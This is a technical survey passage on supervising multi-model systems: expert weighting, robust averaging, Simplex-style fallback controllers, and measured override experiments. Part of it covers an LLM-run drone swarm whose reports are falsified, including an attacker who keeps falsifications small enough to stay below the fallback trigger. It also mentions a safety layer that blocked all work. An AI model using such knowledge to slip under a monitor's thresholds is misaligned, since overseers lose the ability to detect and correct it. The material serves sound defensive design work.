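The multiplicative update works poorly when a specialist is bad for a long time and then becomes useful. Météo-France, the French weather service, had this problem when combining temperature forecasts for 33 stations. Some of the forecasts were deliberately too cold or too warm, which made them poor on average but valuable in extreme weather. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) reports that the weights of these forecasts quickly fell close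 to zero, so the combination could not use them when a cold spell made them the best available. Basing the weights only on recent rounds made the combination react faster but also made it less accurate on average. The remedy was to leave the biased forecasts out of the combination until a separately trained model decided to include them. This reduced both the typical error and the number of large errors.

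Recovery can be slow. In a small example, two specialists start with equal weights, η is 0.5, and in each of 40 rounds the first has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0. The first specialist's weight falls to about two billionths. If their performance then reverses, the first specialist needs 40 good rounds to regain parity, because each good round cancels one bad one. Over those 40 rounds the system's total loss is about 39, even though one of its specialists is always right.

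A floor under the weights prevents most of this. If no weight can fall below 0.01, the ratio between the two can't go below 1 to 99. Recovery then takes (ln 99)/0.5 = 9.2 rounds, so the first specialist overtakes the second in the tenth good round. The loss over the same 40 rounds drops from 39 to about 10, and the floor adds at most 0.4 to the loss during the bad spell.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed a smoother method that became known as the *fixed-share* update. After the multiplicative update, the system takes a fraction α of every weight and divides the proceeds equally among the *d* specialists:

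new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/*d*

No weight can fall below α/*d*. With α = 0.02 and two specialists, the floor is again 0.01, but the failing specialist's weight settles at about 0.025 because it receives a new share in every round. It overtakes the other specialist's weight in the seventh good round.

| Good rounds since the reversal | Weight with no floor | Weight with a hard floor of 0.01 | Weight with fixed share, α = 0.02 |
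|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.00000003 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.00000007 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.975 |

Ordinary regret doesn't measure this benefit, because it compares the system with one specialist over the whole period. *Tracking regret* compares it with the best sequence of specialists that changes at most *k* times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a general bound which in this setting becomes:

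tracking regret ≤ [(*k* + 1) ln *d* + *k* ln(1/α) + (*T* − *k* − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + η*T*/8

Each change of best specialist adds ln *d* + ln(1/α) inside the brackets, so a very small α makes each change add a lot to the bound. The third term accounts for sharing weight in the rounds without a change, and it grows with α. For three specialists, 1,000 rounds and four changes, the best settings are α ≈ 0.004 and η ≈ 0.5, and the bound is 126. That is much more than the 23 above, but the standard is much harder to meet. In Herbster and Warmuth's version, the extra loss grows in proportion to *k* log *n* + *k* log(ℓ/*k*) for *n* specialists and ℓ rounds, so the extra loss per change rises only with the logarithm of the time between changes.

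A hard floor has nearly the same guarantee. Lu and Zhang set theirs at the number of stretches between changes, divided by the product of the number of rounds and the number of specialists. In the example with four changes, the floor is 5/3,000, or about 0.002. A designer who expects specialists to fail and recover often should therefore choose a higher floor than one who expects a single lasting change.

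A floor gives a specialist permanent influence, even if it never recovers. If such a specialist always has a loss of 1 and the others have none, a hard floor of 0.01 adds a total loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds, and fixed share in the two-specialist example adds about 250. The combined influence of broken specialists also grows with their number. If nineteen of twenty are broken, a floor of 0.01 each leaves them with a combined 19% of the weight.

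*Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) reduces this drawback with a method that divides the shared weight according to the specialists' average past weights instead of equally. A specialist that used to be good gets a larger share and regains weight quickly, while the share of one that was never good dwindles. Designers can also add a new model when an old one is unlikely to recover. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) extends fixed share to allow this and uses it to forecast US economic growth, adding a newly fitted model every four years.

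### How much influence a small weight allows

Whether a floor of 0.01 is harmless depends on how the system combines probabilities. In a linear average, if a specialist with weight *w* reports *x* and the others average *r*, the combined probability is *wx* + (1 − *w*)*r*. Moving *x* from 0 to 1 changes this by *w*. A broken specialist at a floor of 0.01 can therefore move the combined probability by at most one percentage point, and can reverse only decisions that were already within that distance of the threshold.

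*Geometric* (or logarithmic) pooling has no such limit. It raises each probability to the power of its specialist's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which go to infinity as *p* approaches 0 or 1. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), two equally weighted forecasts of 0.1% and 50% have a linear average of about 25% and a geometric one of about 3%. Han and De Wilde's retinal system also pools geometrically, since it multiplies its two models' probabilities.

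After the layer halves the vibration model's weight, the pump keeps running under the linear average (0.47) but stops under the geometric pool (0.506). If a loose sensor then made the vibration model output 0.999 instead of 0.9, the linear average would rise only to 0.51, while the geometric pool would rise to 0.83.

A specialist that reports a probability of exactly zero forces the geometric pool to zero, however small its weight. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and treats its absence as a disadvantage of linear pooling. A veto may be right for a specialist that checks for dangerous drug combinations. But reducing the specialist's weight doesn't weaken its veto, so if the specialist breaks, the layer has to reject its output completely.

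The case for geometric pooling depends on calibration. A calibrated specialist that reports 0.1% has strong evidence, and another specialist's forecast of 50% is no reason to ignore it. Neyman and Roughgarden show that a system can learn good weights for geometric pooling if the specialists are calibrated, or at least never understate a probability by more than a constant factor. They also show that without some such condition no method can guarantee vanishing regret under logarithmic loss, because one extreme and wrong forecast can cause a larger loss than all later rounds can recover. A supervisory layer intervenes when it doubts a specialist, so it can't assume that the specialist is calibrated. One solution is to limit the reported probabilities as well as the weights. If the system raises reports below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers reports above 0.99 to 0.99, a specialist with weight 0.1 can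 move a pooled forecast of 0.5 no lower than 0.39 and no higher than 0.61.

### Medians and trimmed means

Down-weighting requires identifying which specialist looks unreliable, whereas robust averages limit every specialist's influence without singling one out. The median takes the middle value. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the *trimmed mean* as the average of the values that remain after removing a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest.

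Suppose five specialists estimate the same probability as 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 1.00, and the last one is faulty. The ordinary mean is 0.42, but the median and the mean after trimming one value from each end are both 0.30. If the fourth specialist also fails and reports 1.00, the median is still 0.30, but the trimmed mean rises to 0.52. If the third then fails and reports 1.00 too, the median rises to 1.00.

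Trimming works as long as the number of faulty values is no larger than the number trimmed from each end. Any faulty value above all the sound ones is then removed, as is any below them all, so every remaining value lies within the range of the sound ones. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) includes a short proof. An average's *breakdown point* is the share of inputs that someone must corrupt to move it arbitrarily far. For the trimmed mean, according to *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025), this is roughly the fraction trimmed from each end, which must be less than half.

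Accuracy falls well before that limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the trimmed mean's squared error by the variance of the sound values multiplied by 6*f*/(*n* − 2*f*) × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)), where *f* of the *n* inputs are faulty. With eleven specialists, this factor is 0.7 for one faulty input, 5.8 for three and 180 for five.

Much of the recent theory about the median and the trimmed mean concerns distributed computing, where the faulty inputs are often a few hostile machines. Specialists in a multi-model system are more likely to share errors. If three of five specialists rely on the same broken thermometer, the median will reflect the error. Language models also tend to give the same wrong answer, which has the same effect. How well these methods work therefore depends on how many specialists could be wrong together, which can be most of them even if each is rarely wrong.

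A layer may also silence only a limited number of specialists at once. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the median's reliability depends on the share of faulty inputs among those taking part, which may differ from their share of the whole pool. Suppose up to *f* of *n* specialists may be wrong together, and the layer mistakenly removes *k* sound ones. The sound specialists keep a majority only if *n* − *k* > 2*f*. The layer may therefore remove at most two of nine specialists when *f* = 3, and none of three when *f* = 1.

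A supervisory layer can mistakenly down-weight more sound specialists than it can mistakenly exclude. A weighted median takes the value at which half the total weight lies on either side, so the sound specialists need more than half the weight. If *f* of the *n* specialists are faulty and the layer halves the weights of *k* sound ones, the condition becomes *n* − *k*/2 > 2*f*. With nine specialists and *f* = 3, the layer can halve the weights of up to five sound specialists, but it can exclude only two.

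Robust averages may also be unsuitable for specialists, because they assume that all the models are estimating the same thing and that an outlier is therefore probably wrong. The pump's three models measure different things, and their median of 0.3 would keep the pump running even if the vibration model had correctly identified a worn bearing that the others can't detect.

### When the right answer doesn't arrive

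The regret guarantees require the system to find out the right answer and compute every specialist's loss. Some systems can do this automatically. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) chooses among small draft models that propose words for a larger model to check, so it can score even the draft models it did not use. In its experiments, multiplicative updates did better than methods that learn only from the chosen model.

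A medical system may learn the correct diagnosis weeks later or never. Until then, its supervisory layer has only proxies such as confidence or agreement between specialists. It can apply the same update to a proxy, but then the guarantee covers only the proxy. For example, if the layer assigns a loss of 1 to any specialist that disagrees with the majority and η is 0.5, a specialist that is alone in being right ten times has its weight reduced by a factor of 148 relative to the others. The regret bound still holds, but it guarantees only that the system's proxy loss will be nearly as low as that of the specialist that agrees most with the majority.

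Late outcome data may do less damage than inaccurate data. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* tested multiplicative weights on an existing forecaster and two models that correct it, using losses that arrived only after the forecast period. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecaster, the largest deterioration was 0.15% and the largest improvement was 11.5%. The study also covered electricity demand in seven European zones, where grid operators publish provisional figures first and settled figures later. Judged by the settled figures, the system improved on the original forecast in only four zones when the correcting models learned from provisional figures, but in all seven when they learned from settled figures, even with a thirty-day delay. The models that learned from provisional figures shared a bias, and a weighted average cannot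 remove an error that all its inputs share.

Waiting for the answers works only if the specialists change slowly compared with the delay. If a specialist breaks and an engineer repairs it within a week, but the answers take thirty days to arrive, the system leaves its weight unchanged while it is broken and cuts it after the repair.

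## Theory: falling back to a trusted substitute, and returning from it

When the right answers arrive too late to adjust a specialist's weight, the supervisory layer can still hand the decision to a substitute. In a system that acts continuously, such as an aircraft or a power grid, the handover has to happen while the substitute can still prevent a failure. Control engineers' best-known solution to this problem is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues.

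### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts. An *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A *baseline controller* is simpler and has a proof of safety or a long record of safe use. A *decision module* passes on the advanced controller's commands until it has to switch to the baseline. In a multi-model system, these parts correspond to the specialist, the fallback and the supervisory layer.

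*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list first. It may only rearrange the items, and it has a time limit. Verified code then quickly checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final output is always correct.

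Control systems rarely allow such a check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct when it is issued. The decision module therefore checks whether the system would still be stable after the command. According to Sha, it should reject any command that might lead to instability and treat the others as correct. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs complex normal control software with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

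### When to switch

A state is *recoverable* if the baseline can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A system can be undamaged but already in an unrecoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second from 60 metres away. The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from speed *v*. The decision module acts every half second, and the advanced controller keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s².

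| | Distance to wall | Speed | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 m | 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 20.0 m |
| After one half-second of acceleration | 49.8 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 5.7 m |
| After a second half-second | 39.0 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | −9.4 m |

The module can allow the first command because the car could still stop afterwards. It has to reject the second and brake at once, even though the car is nearly 50 metres from the wall and its margin is still positive. If the module waited until the margin was negative, the car would hit the wall at almost 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

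Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) state the general rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. The module must switch if the proposed command could lead to an unsafe state during the next control period, or to an unrecoverable state at the end of it. If neither is possible, the next state is recoverable too, and the module can repeat the check there. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe indefinitely, whatever the advanced controller does.

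This rule needs a practical way to recognise recoverable states. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and positive only where the baseline can keep the system safe. The margin in the table serves as the car's barrier certificate. Damare and colleagues predict the function's value one period ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtract the largest possible prediction error. The module switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the system could leave its normal operating range within the period, because the error limit holds only inside that range.

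Uncertainty in the prediction makes the switch come earlier. If the prediction for the car could be wrong by 6 metres, the module would have to refuse the first command as well, since the predicted margin is only 5.7 metres. Even so, the switch need not come much earlier than necessary. In tests on small power grids, described in *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, it came on average only a few control periods before a safety violation would have occurred.

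Some newer designs give a safety certificate an expiry time. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the system falls back as soon as the active certificate has no more than one sampling interval left. Engineers must show beforehand that the fallback can handle every state in which the switch could happen. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes choosing the best moment to switch by weighing how recoverable the system is, how much better the recovery controller would do than the current one, and how abrupt the handover would be. The method considers only moments before the current controller first loses its certificate, even if the system would later return to the certified region.

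### Checking the plan instead of proving the baseline

Engineers often can't prove that a baseline is safe, particularly if it is itself a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline builds a plan that starts with this command and should end somewhere permanently safe, such as a car parked at the roadside.
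3. The decision module simulates the plan, or computes every state it could lead to if the system's behavior is uncertain.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan it approved.

Both controllers can be wrong without endangering the system, because every command comes from a plan that has passed the check. But the guarantee requires a safe plan at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system. In one demonstration, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but with them all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

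A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this guarantee. In one experiment, a robot's safety layer blocked all work. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second property, which they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the baseline always finds such a plan, and the module always accepts it. The proof doesn't establish how often a less capable baseline will cause unnecessary interventions.

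Checking safety at runtime takes computing time, while safe regions calculated in advance tend to be too conservative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches by measuring each backup controller's behavior beforehand and using the results to construct a safe region for the current conditions. The method also uses several backup controllers, since one may be able to recover where another can't. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond control period.

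### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline stays in control permanently once it has taken over. This prevents repeated switching, but after a single false alarm the system can no longer use its better controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the condition that caused the switch has cleared, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or an operator's approval. Unlatched systems can switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out equipment and interrupts other components.

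Damare and colleagues use the Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains a neural controller while the baseline controls the system. They return control to the neural controller when the barrier function's value is at least *m* times the amount it changes in one period and the system is far enough inside its operating range. For example, if the value is 6 and changes by 0.5 per period, it would take twelve periods to reach zero at that rate, which meets the first condition for *m* = 10.

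The car example shows that this is only a rule of thumb. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. If the module measures the margin's rate of change during braking, it gets zero and immediately returns control to a controller that would still accelerate. The car remains safe because the switching rule will stop the next bad command, but control may alternate between the two controllers. Damare and colleagues mention a stricter test, based on the fastest possible change, which prevents this alternation but may leave the baseline in control longer than necessary.

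A minimum dwell time prevents rapid alternation directly and can be necessary for stability. Suppose a switch can multiply the system's deviation from its target by up to four, after which the deviation shrinks by 20% per step. After six steps it may still be slightly larger than before the switch, but after seven it is smaller. A system that switches more often than every seven steps can therefore become unstable, even if both controllers are stable on their own. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates minimum dwell times for systems that use learned and fallback controllers, and bounds the total number of steps spent in fallback.

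### How long to let a controller recover

Some controllers can adapt to a fault if they have enough time. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) tested one that identifies which of a simulated spacecraft's actuators has failed and adjusts its commands. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none. But an adapting controller can look unreliable at first, so a safety layer that switches to a safe mode and stays there can prevent a recovery that was about to succeed.

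Shojaei uses the split conformal method to set a *recovery deadline*, a limit on how long the controller may take to recover. In the simplest version, the deadline for a 95% guarantee is the 95th shortest of 99 recorded recovery times, say 40 seconds. If the controller has not recovered by then, the layer falls back, which interrupts at most about one in twenty recoveries that would have succeeded. With a deadline certificate, Shojaei's controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the safety layer still caught the cases where it failed to recover.

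Such a deadline limits unnecessary fallbacks, but it doesn't make waiting safe. If the baseline can rescue the spacecraft only during the first 25 seconds, a 40-second deadline is too long. The layer should fall back at the deadline or at the last recoverable moment, whichever comes first. The conformal guarantee also fails if new faults take longer to overcome than the recorded ones. Outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller scored only 57% to 67%, so the system would rely on its fallback much more often there.

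### Dwell time and readmission in a drone swarm

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) builds these ideas into a system run by a language model. Three simulated drones collect data from 20 ground sensors over 30 five-second time slots. In each slot, the language model reads reports of every sensor's backlog, battery level and connection quality, then decides which sensors the drones should visit. An attacker falsifies the reports to send the drones to the wrong sensors.

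The supervisory layer checks whether each report is authentic and physically plausible, and whether the resulting schedule is acceptable. It switches to a fallback when at least four of the last five slots (more than 60%) have failed a check. The fallback stays in control for at least three slots. The language model returns only after three consecutive clean slots, so one good report during an attack does not restore it.

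The fallback is a fixed rule that favours sensors with a large backlog and a long time since their last visit. It uses no language model, and it relies on the drones' own visit records and the last backlog figures that passed the checks instead of the current reports. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) likewise restricts its recovery policy to a designated set of fallback measurements. Without this separation, the fault that disabled the specialist could also disable the substitute.

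Homaei and colleagues compared several defences over 30 simulated missions, counting failed transmissions as lost packets:

| Situation | Average packets lost | Relative to no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 39.9 | 1.00 |
| Attack, no defence | 125.0 | 3.13 |
| Attack, falsified values replaced with the last accepted ones | 224.0 | 5.61 |
| The same, plus the fallback | 89.4 | 2.24 |
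| Attack, unacceptable schedules repaired, reports not checked | 93.1 | 2.33 |

Detecting the attack and reusing the old values did more damage than having no defence. Because the attack never stopped, the values were never updated, and the language model kept planning from outdated ones. The fallback reduced the losses by 60%, but it was in control 93.3% of the time and still lost more than twice as many packets as an unattacked system. Homaei and colleagues didn't run the fallback for a full mission with accurate reports, so how much harm a long false alarm would do is unknown.

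The trigger rarely misfired. Without an attack, the fallback was active in about three of 900 slots (0.3%), which is the shortest time it can stay active. False rejections still seem to come in runs. If they occurred independently in 2% of slots, four rejections in five slots would happen less than once in a million slots. One likely cause is that later checks compare new reports with values the layer itself replaced. A trigger that counts failures within a window should therefore use false-alarm rates measured over whole sequences.

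An attacker can also stay below the trigger. In one test, an attacker who knew the rules kept the falsifications small, and the fallback was active only 0.7% of the time. Losses were 8% higher than without an attack, because the other checks tightly limited what the attacker could falsify. Without those checks, the 60% trigger would have let an attacker corrupt three of every five slots.

### The smallest sufficient intervention

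Replacing a command completely is often more than safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the supervisory layer solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose the action closest to the proposed one, among all actions that keep the system recoverable

When the car is 49.8 metres from the wall at 21 m/s, the advanced controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The baseline would brake at 5 m/s², but braking at 2.24 m/s² for the next half second is enough to keep the car recoverable, so the layer does that instead. Such corrections change smoothly with the situation, so they avoid the abrupt switching of Simplex, but they take more computation.

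Choosing the smallest intervention at each step can make the total intervention larger than necessary. After half a second of mild braking, the car's margin is exactly zero, and only full braking will keep it recoverable from then on. Braking slightly harder at first would have left room for a gentler stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that a designer can also measure closeness by the total deviation over time, which takes later interventions into account.

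The drone system applies the same principle to schedules. If a schedule breaks one of its limits, the layer reassigns one drone at a time until the schedule is acceptable. This removed 37.5% of the losses caused by the attack, even though the layer didn't detect the attack, and added only 0.6 lost packets per mission when there was no attack. The repair uses visit records and known positions, so falsified reports can't influence it.

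### Who decides what is acceptable

An optimisation of this kind is only as good as its *admissible region*, the set of outcomes the layer treats as acceptable. For the car, physics largely determines the region. In the drone system, no sensor may wait more than 18 slots for a visit. Homaei and colleagues chose 18 because it was the longest wait in test missions without an attack. A limit of 14 would have triggered repairs in 53.3% of attacked slots instead of 39.5%, but also in 5.8% of normal ones.

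They couldn't set their other limit this way. It restricts the share of visits that any two sensors may receive, and this share was almost the same with and without an attack (at most 13 and 14 visits out of 36). They set the limit at 15, and it never had any effect. A region based on past behavior can also carry over past faults. If the normal schedule had always neglected one sensor, the limit would have allowed that to continue.

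Pilots helped set the limit on when Auto GCAS, a system that steers F-16 fighters away from the ground, may take over. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. The designers concluded from this that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

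A multi-model system that gives a diagnosis or a credit decision has no physical boundary like the ground, so somebody has to decide which errors are unacceptable and how many correct answers the system may give up to avoid them. If the engineers who build the supervisory layer also define its region, they can make it look successful by choosing limits that it seldom breaks. The people harmed by errors and delays should therefore have a say in the limits, as the pilots did.

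### Graded escalation

Many designs start with a small intervention and move to stronger ones if the problem continues. In the drone system, a report that fails its authenticity check but agrees with independent predictions probably has a transmission fault, so the layer repairs it locally. An authentic report that contradicts those predictions is more serious, so the layer escalates it to the component that controls the fallback.

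This approach is risky because the response that looks mildest, reusing an old report, caused the largest losses in the table, and the full fallback caused the smallest. Designers should therefore order the steps by their measured effect on the outcome, including the effect of many repetitions. A time limit on each step would also help, because reusing an old value for one slot may do little damage, but reusing it for a whole mission was worse than accepting false reports.

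*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) bases the response on an estimate of current risk. Its system requests the right answers for a small number of recent cases and combines them with monitoring signals to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. The bound remains valid however often the system checks it. This allows a supervisory layer to escalate when there is evidence of harm rather than when alarms have accumulated, but the layer still has to wait for the answers it requests.

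### What carries over to language models

Simplex works well for vehicles because sensors can measure their state, engineers can use physics to predict what a command will do, and there is usually a safe way to stop. Systems built on language models often lack all three, and their substitutes are seldom proven safe.

Sha's sorting design carries over when software can check an output completely. If a language model proposes a timetable, for example, a program can confirm that no room is booked twice and use a simple verified scheduler if the check fails. A test suite for code is a weaker check, because code can pass every test and still be wrong. A medical diagnosis has no such check. The system may be unable to take over after it releases a diagnosis, so the layer has to judge the answer in advance. Whether to use the substitute then depends on whether it is more accurate on flagged cases,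 as with any other replacement.

Language-model agents that carry out tasks are closer to the control setting. For them, a state is recoverable roughly when the system can undo the actions that led to it. If an agent makes mistakes while editing a copy of a database, the system can discard the copy. If the agent deletes the original and there is no backup, the system has nothing to fall back on. A supervisory layer could therefore allow reversible actions freely and reserve its strictest checks for irreversible ones, without having to judge whether each action is wise.

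But stopping an agent is not always safe. If it stops halfway through transferring customer records, both databases may be incomplete. Before the agent starts, Black-Box Simplex would require a tested plan for finishing or reversing the transfer. It would also require an accurate model of the consequences, which is unrealistic for an email to a customer or a change to a system that other people are using.

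The monitor is another weak point. The guarantee in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* holds only if the monitor misses no fault before it triggers the fallback. A detector that catches 80% of a specialist's errors doesn't meet this condition, though it would help reduce the average error rate. The drone system's substitute is also supported only by test results, not by a proof. For most language-model systems, the realistic claim is that falling back reduces errors by a measured amount under tested conditions.

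### Fallbacks that nobody uses

A substitute that looks reliable may still fail when the system needs it. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its online services. Fallbacks run only when something else has already failed, and those conditions are hard to reproduce in tests, so a mistake in the fallback can go unnoticed for months or years.

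Gabrielson's main example is an outage around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery speeds, which came from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't handle all the requests, so each web server kept a cache of recent results. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up, the whole website went down, and Amazon's fulfilment centres around the world stopped working. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have stopped customers from seeing delivery speeds.

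A safety proof for the fallback would have helped only if it had covered this load. The same could happen in a multi-model system if many specialists fail together and all their cases go to one small model or one team of reviewers. AWS recommends making the main system more reliable first. If a fallback is essential, engineers should run it continuously alongside the main system and sometimes use its answer, so that faults appear during normal operation.

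In a multi-model system, this routine use of the substitute lowers accuracy by a small, predictable amount. If the substitute is ten percentage points less accurate than the specialist, giving it a random 2% of cases lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. It also lets engineers check regularly whether the substitute works. But a small share of ordinary cases doesn't show whether the substitute can handle the full load or how accurate it is on the difficult cases that trigger alarms, so engineers also need load tests and a sample of flagged cases.

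Capping the fallback's direct queries at what the database could handle would have contained Amazon's 2001 outage. Some pages would have appeared without delivery speeds, but the rest of the website could have kept running.

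## Experiments on overriding a default answer

For most systems built on language models, no proof guarantees the substitute answer, so the case for overriding the default rests on measurement. Researchers run the same cases with and without the supervisory layer, then count the errors it repairs and the correct answers it harms. In *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026), a broad rule for correcting a baseline's choice between two candidates replaced 234 of 1,440 decisions, and 188 of the replacements turned a right decision into a wrong one. Even if the other 46 were all repairs, the rule lowered accuracy by 9.9 percentage points. Overriding went much better in one test of *BridgeRouter* (2026), a system that can switch from a default model to an alternative. After one training run, the system repaired 1,430 errors and harmed 385 correct answers.

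Two recent medical experiments go further, because they add an explicit safeguard to the override and publish enough figures to check what it contributed.

### A retinal specialist, a generalist and a gate

Han and De Wilde's RetiDual-Select diagnoses eye disease from cross-sectional scans of the retina. Its specialist is RETFound, which was trained on retinal images, and its generalist is the image-reading part of MedSigLIP, which was trained on a wider range of medical data. Each gives a calibrated probability for every possible diagnosis.

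The reference decision is a *product of experts*, which is geometric pooling with equal weights. The system multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results. A small logistic regression, the *adaptive gate*, produces an alternative by setting a weight α between 0 and 1 for the specialist on each image. Its inputs include the models' confidence and the distance between their probabilities. Han and De Wilde trained the gate to predict which model gives the true diagnosis a higher probability.

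Suppose the specialist gives a 90% probability that an eye is healthy and the generalist gives 20%. The product is 69%, so the reference decision is "healthy". If the gate sets α to 0.2, the probability falls to 34% and the decision changes to "diseased". At α = 0.5 the gate's decision always matches the reference, so only weights away from 0.5 can cause repairs or harms.

A second logistic regression, the *harm guard*, limits when the gate may override the reference. It estimates the risk that the reference is right and the gate's answer is wrong, and the system keeps the reference if this risk reaches a fixed threshold. Han and De Wilde chose the threshold on validation data so that the guard would catch at least 80% of these harms while blocking the gate as seldom as possible. A separate score then determines whether the final answer goes to a person for review.

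A gate can improve little on undamaged images. The product was right on 98.76% of the 968 test images in Kermany-4, a public dataset with four diagnoses, and on 96.42% of the 2,797 in OCT-C8, which has eight. It was more accurate than either model alone on both datasets. Exactly one of the two models was right on 43 images in Kermany-4 and 173 in OCT-C8, and the product already got many of those right. A perfect rule for choosing between the models would have got 7 more images right than the product on Kermany-4 and 45 more on OCT-C8. The actual gate did not improve accuracy on Kermany-4 and lowered it by 0.11 percentage points on OCT-C8.

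### Gains from one kind of damage

Han and De Wilde then damaged the test images with blur, noise, lower contrast, lower brightness or JPEG compression, each at three levels, giving 15 conditions. Without the guard, the gate raised average accuracy across these conditions by 0.30 points on Kermany-4 and 1.27 on OCT-C8. Nearly all of this gain came from the most severe loss of contrast, where accuracy rose by 4.65 and 19.88 points. Over the other 14 conditions, the average change was −0.01 points on Kermany-4 and −0.06 on OCT-C8.

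Severe contrast loss was unusual because it harmed the specialist far more than the generalist. The specialist's accuracy fell by about 40 points on Kermany-4 and 57 on OCT-C8, while the generalist's fell by only two or three. On Kermany-4, the share of images that exactly one model got right rose from 4.4% to 42.4%. On OCT-C8, it started at 6.2% and reached 56.6%. The gate correctly moved weight to the generalist.

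However, a simpler remedy, stretching the range of brightness in each image back out, restored nearly normal accuracy and removed most of the gate's advantage. Han and De Wilde accept that correcting the image is the more direct solution when the fault is known. The gate is useful for faults that the system can't identify, provided they affect one model much more than the other.

### A gate that follows the wrong model

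Severe blur on OCT-C8 also made the generalist relatively more reliable, but this time the gate shifted weight towards the specialist. When exactly one model was right, the gate favoured the correct model only 34.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. Accuracy fell 1.39 points below the reference, a difference of about 39 images. The same blur on Kermany-4 produced a gain of 1.86 points because the gate shifted weight in the right direction.

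A large difference in reliability between the models therefore increases the effect of an override but doesn't make it more likely to be right. Across the 30 combinations of dataset and condition, the gate gained an average of 0.96 points when it moved towards the model that had become relatively more reliable and lost an average of 0.40 when it moved away from it. This pattern was weaker without severe contrast loss. A running system can't check whether the gate is moving towards that model, because doing so requires the correct answers.

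### What the harm guard costs

The guard had different effects on the two datasets:

| Change in accuracy against the reference | Kermany-4, gate alone | Kermany-4, with guard | OCT-C8, gate alone | OCT-C8, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 conditions | +0.30 | +0.10 | +1.27 | +1.33 |
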